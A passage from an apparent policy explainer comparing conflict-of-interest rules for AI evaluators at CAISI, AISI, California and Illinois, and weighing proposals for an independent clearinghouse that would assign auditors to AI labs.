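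| May they seek a job there during the test? | No | Yes | Only if they stop the test | They should tell their manager |
| May they join the lab soon afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limits on contacting government | Yes, unless the department makes them wait |
| Does the public learn of their conflicts? | Not from the registry | Yes, apart from redactions | Rarely | Almost never |

CAISI's staff already face stricter rules on shares than private auditors do. California's rule on past jobs is stricter in that no official can authorise an exception, but more lenient in that it covers only people who worked on the subject of the audit. AISI's written rules on recent employment are looser than California's. Illinois will reveal more about its auditors' conflicts than any of the three governments routinely reveals about its own testers.

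Disclosure wouldn't stop a lab from choosing a friendly auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote it, compares the current system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also supported pooling the money that pays evaluators.

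Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, uses the same example to argue against relying on a market of private auditors at all. Rating agencies that refused a high grade lost the customer immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating came years later. Assigning auditors centrally would weaken the incentive to please the customer, because a lab couldn't switch to another auditor. But the proposed fees are voluntary, so a lab that disliked its auditor might leave the scheme.

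NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* warns that overly strict accreditation requirements could reduce the already small supply of evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that a body with early access to every lab's models would be an exceptionally valuable target for spies. AISI and CAISI depend on the labs for access rather than fees, so assigning testers neutrally would help them only if the labs also had to give the assigned testers access.
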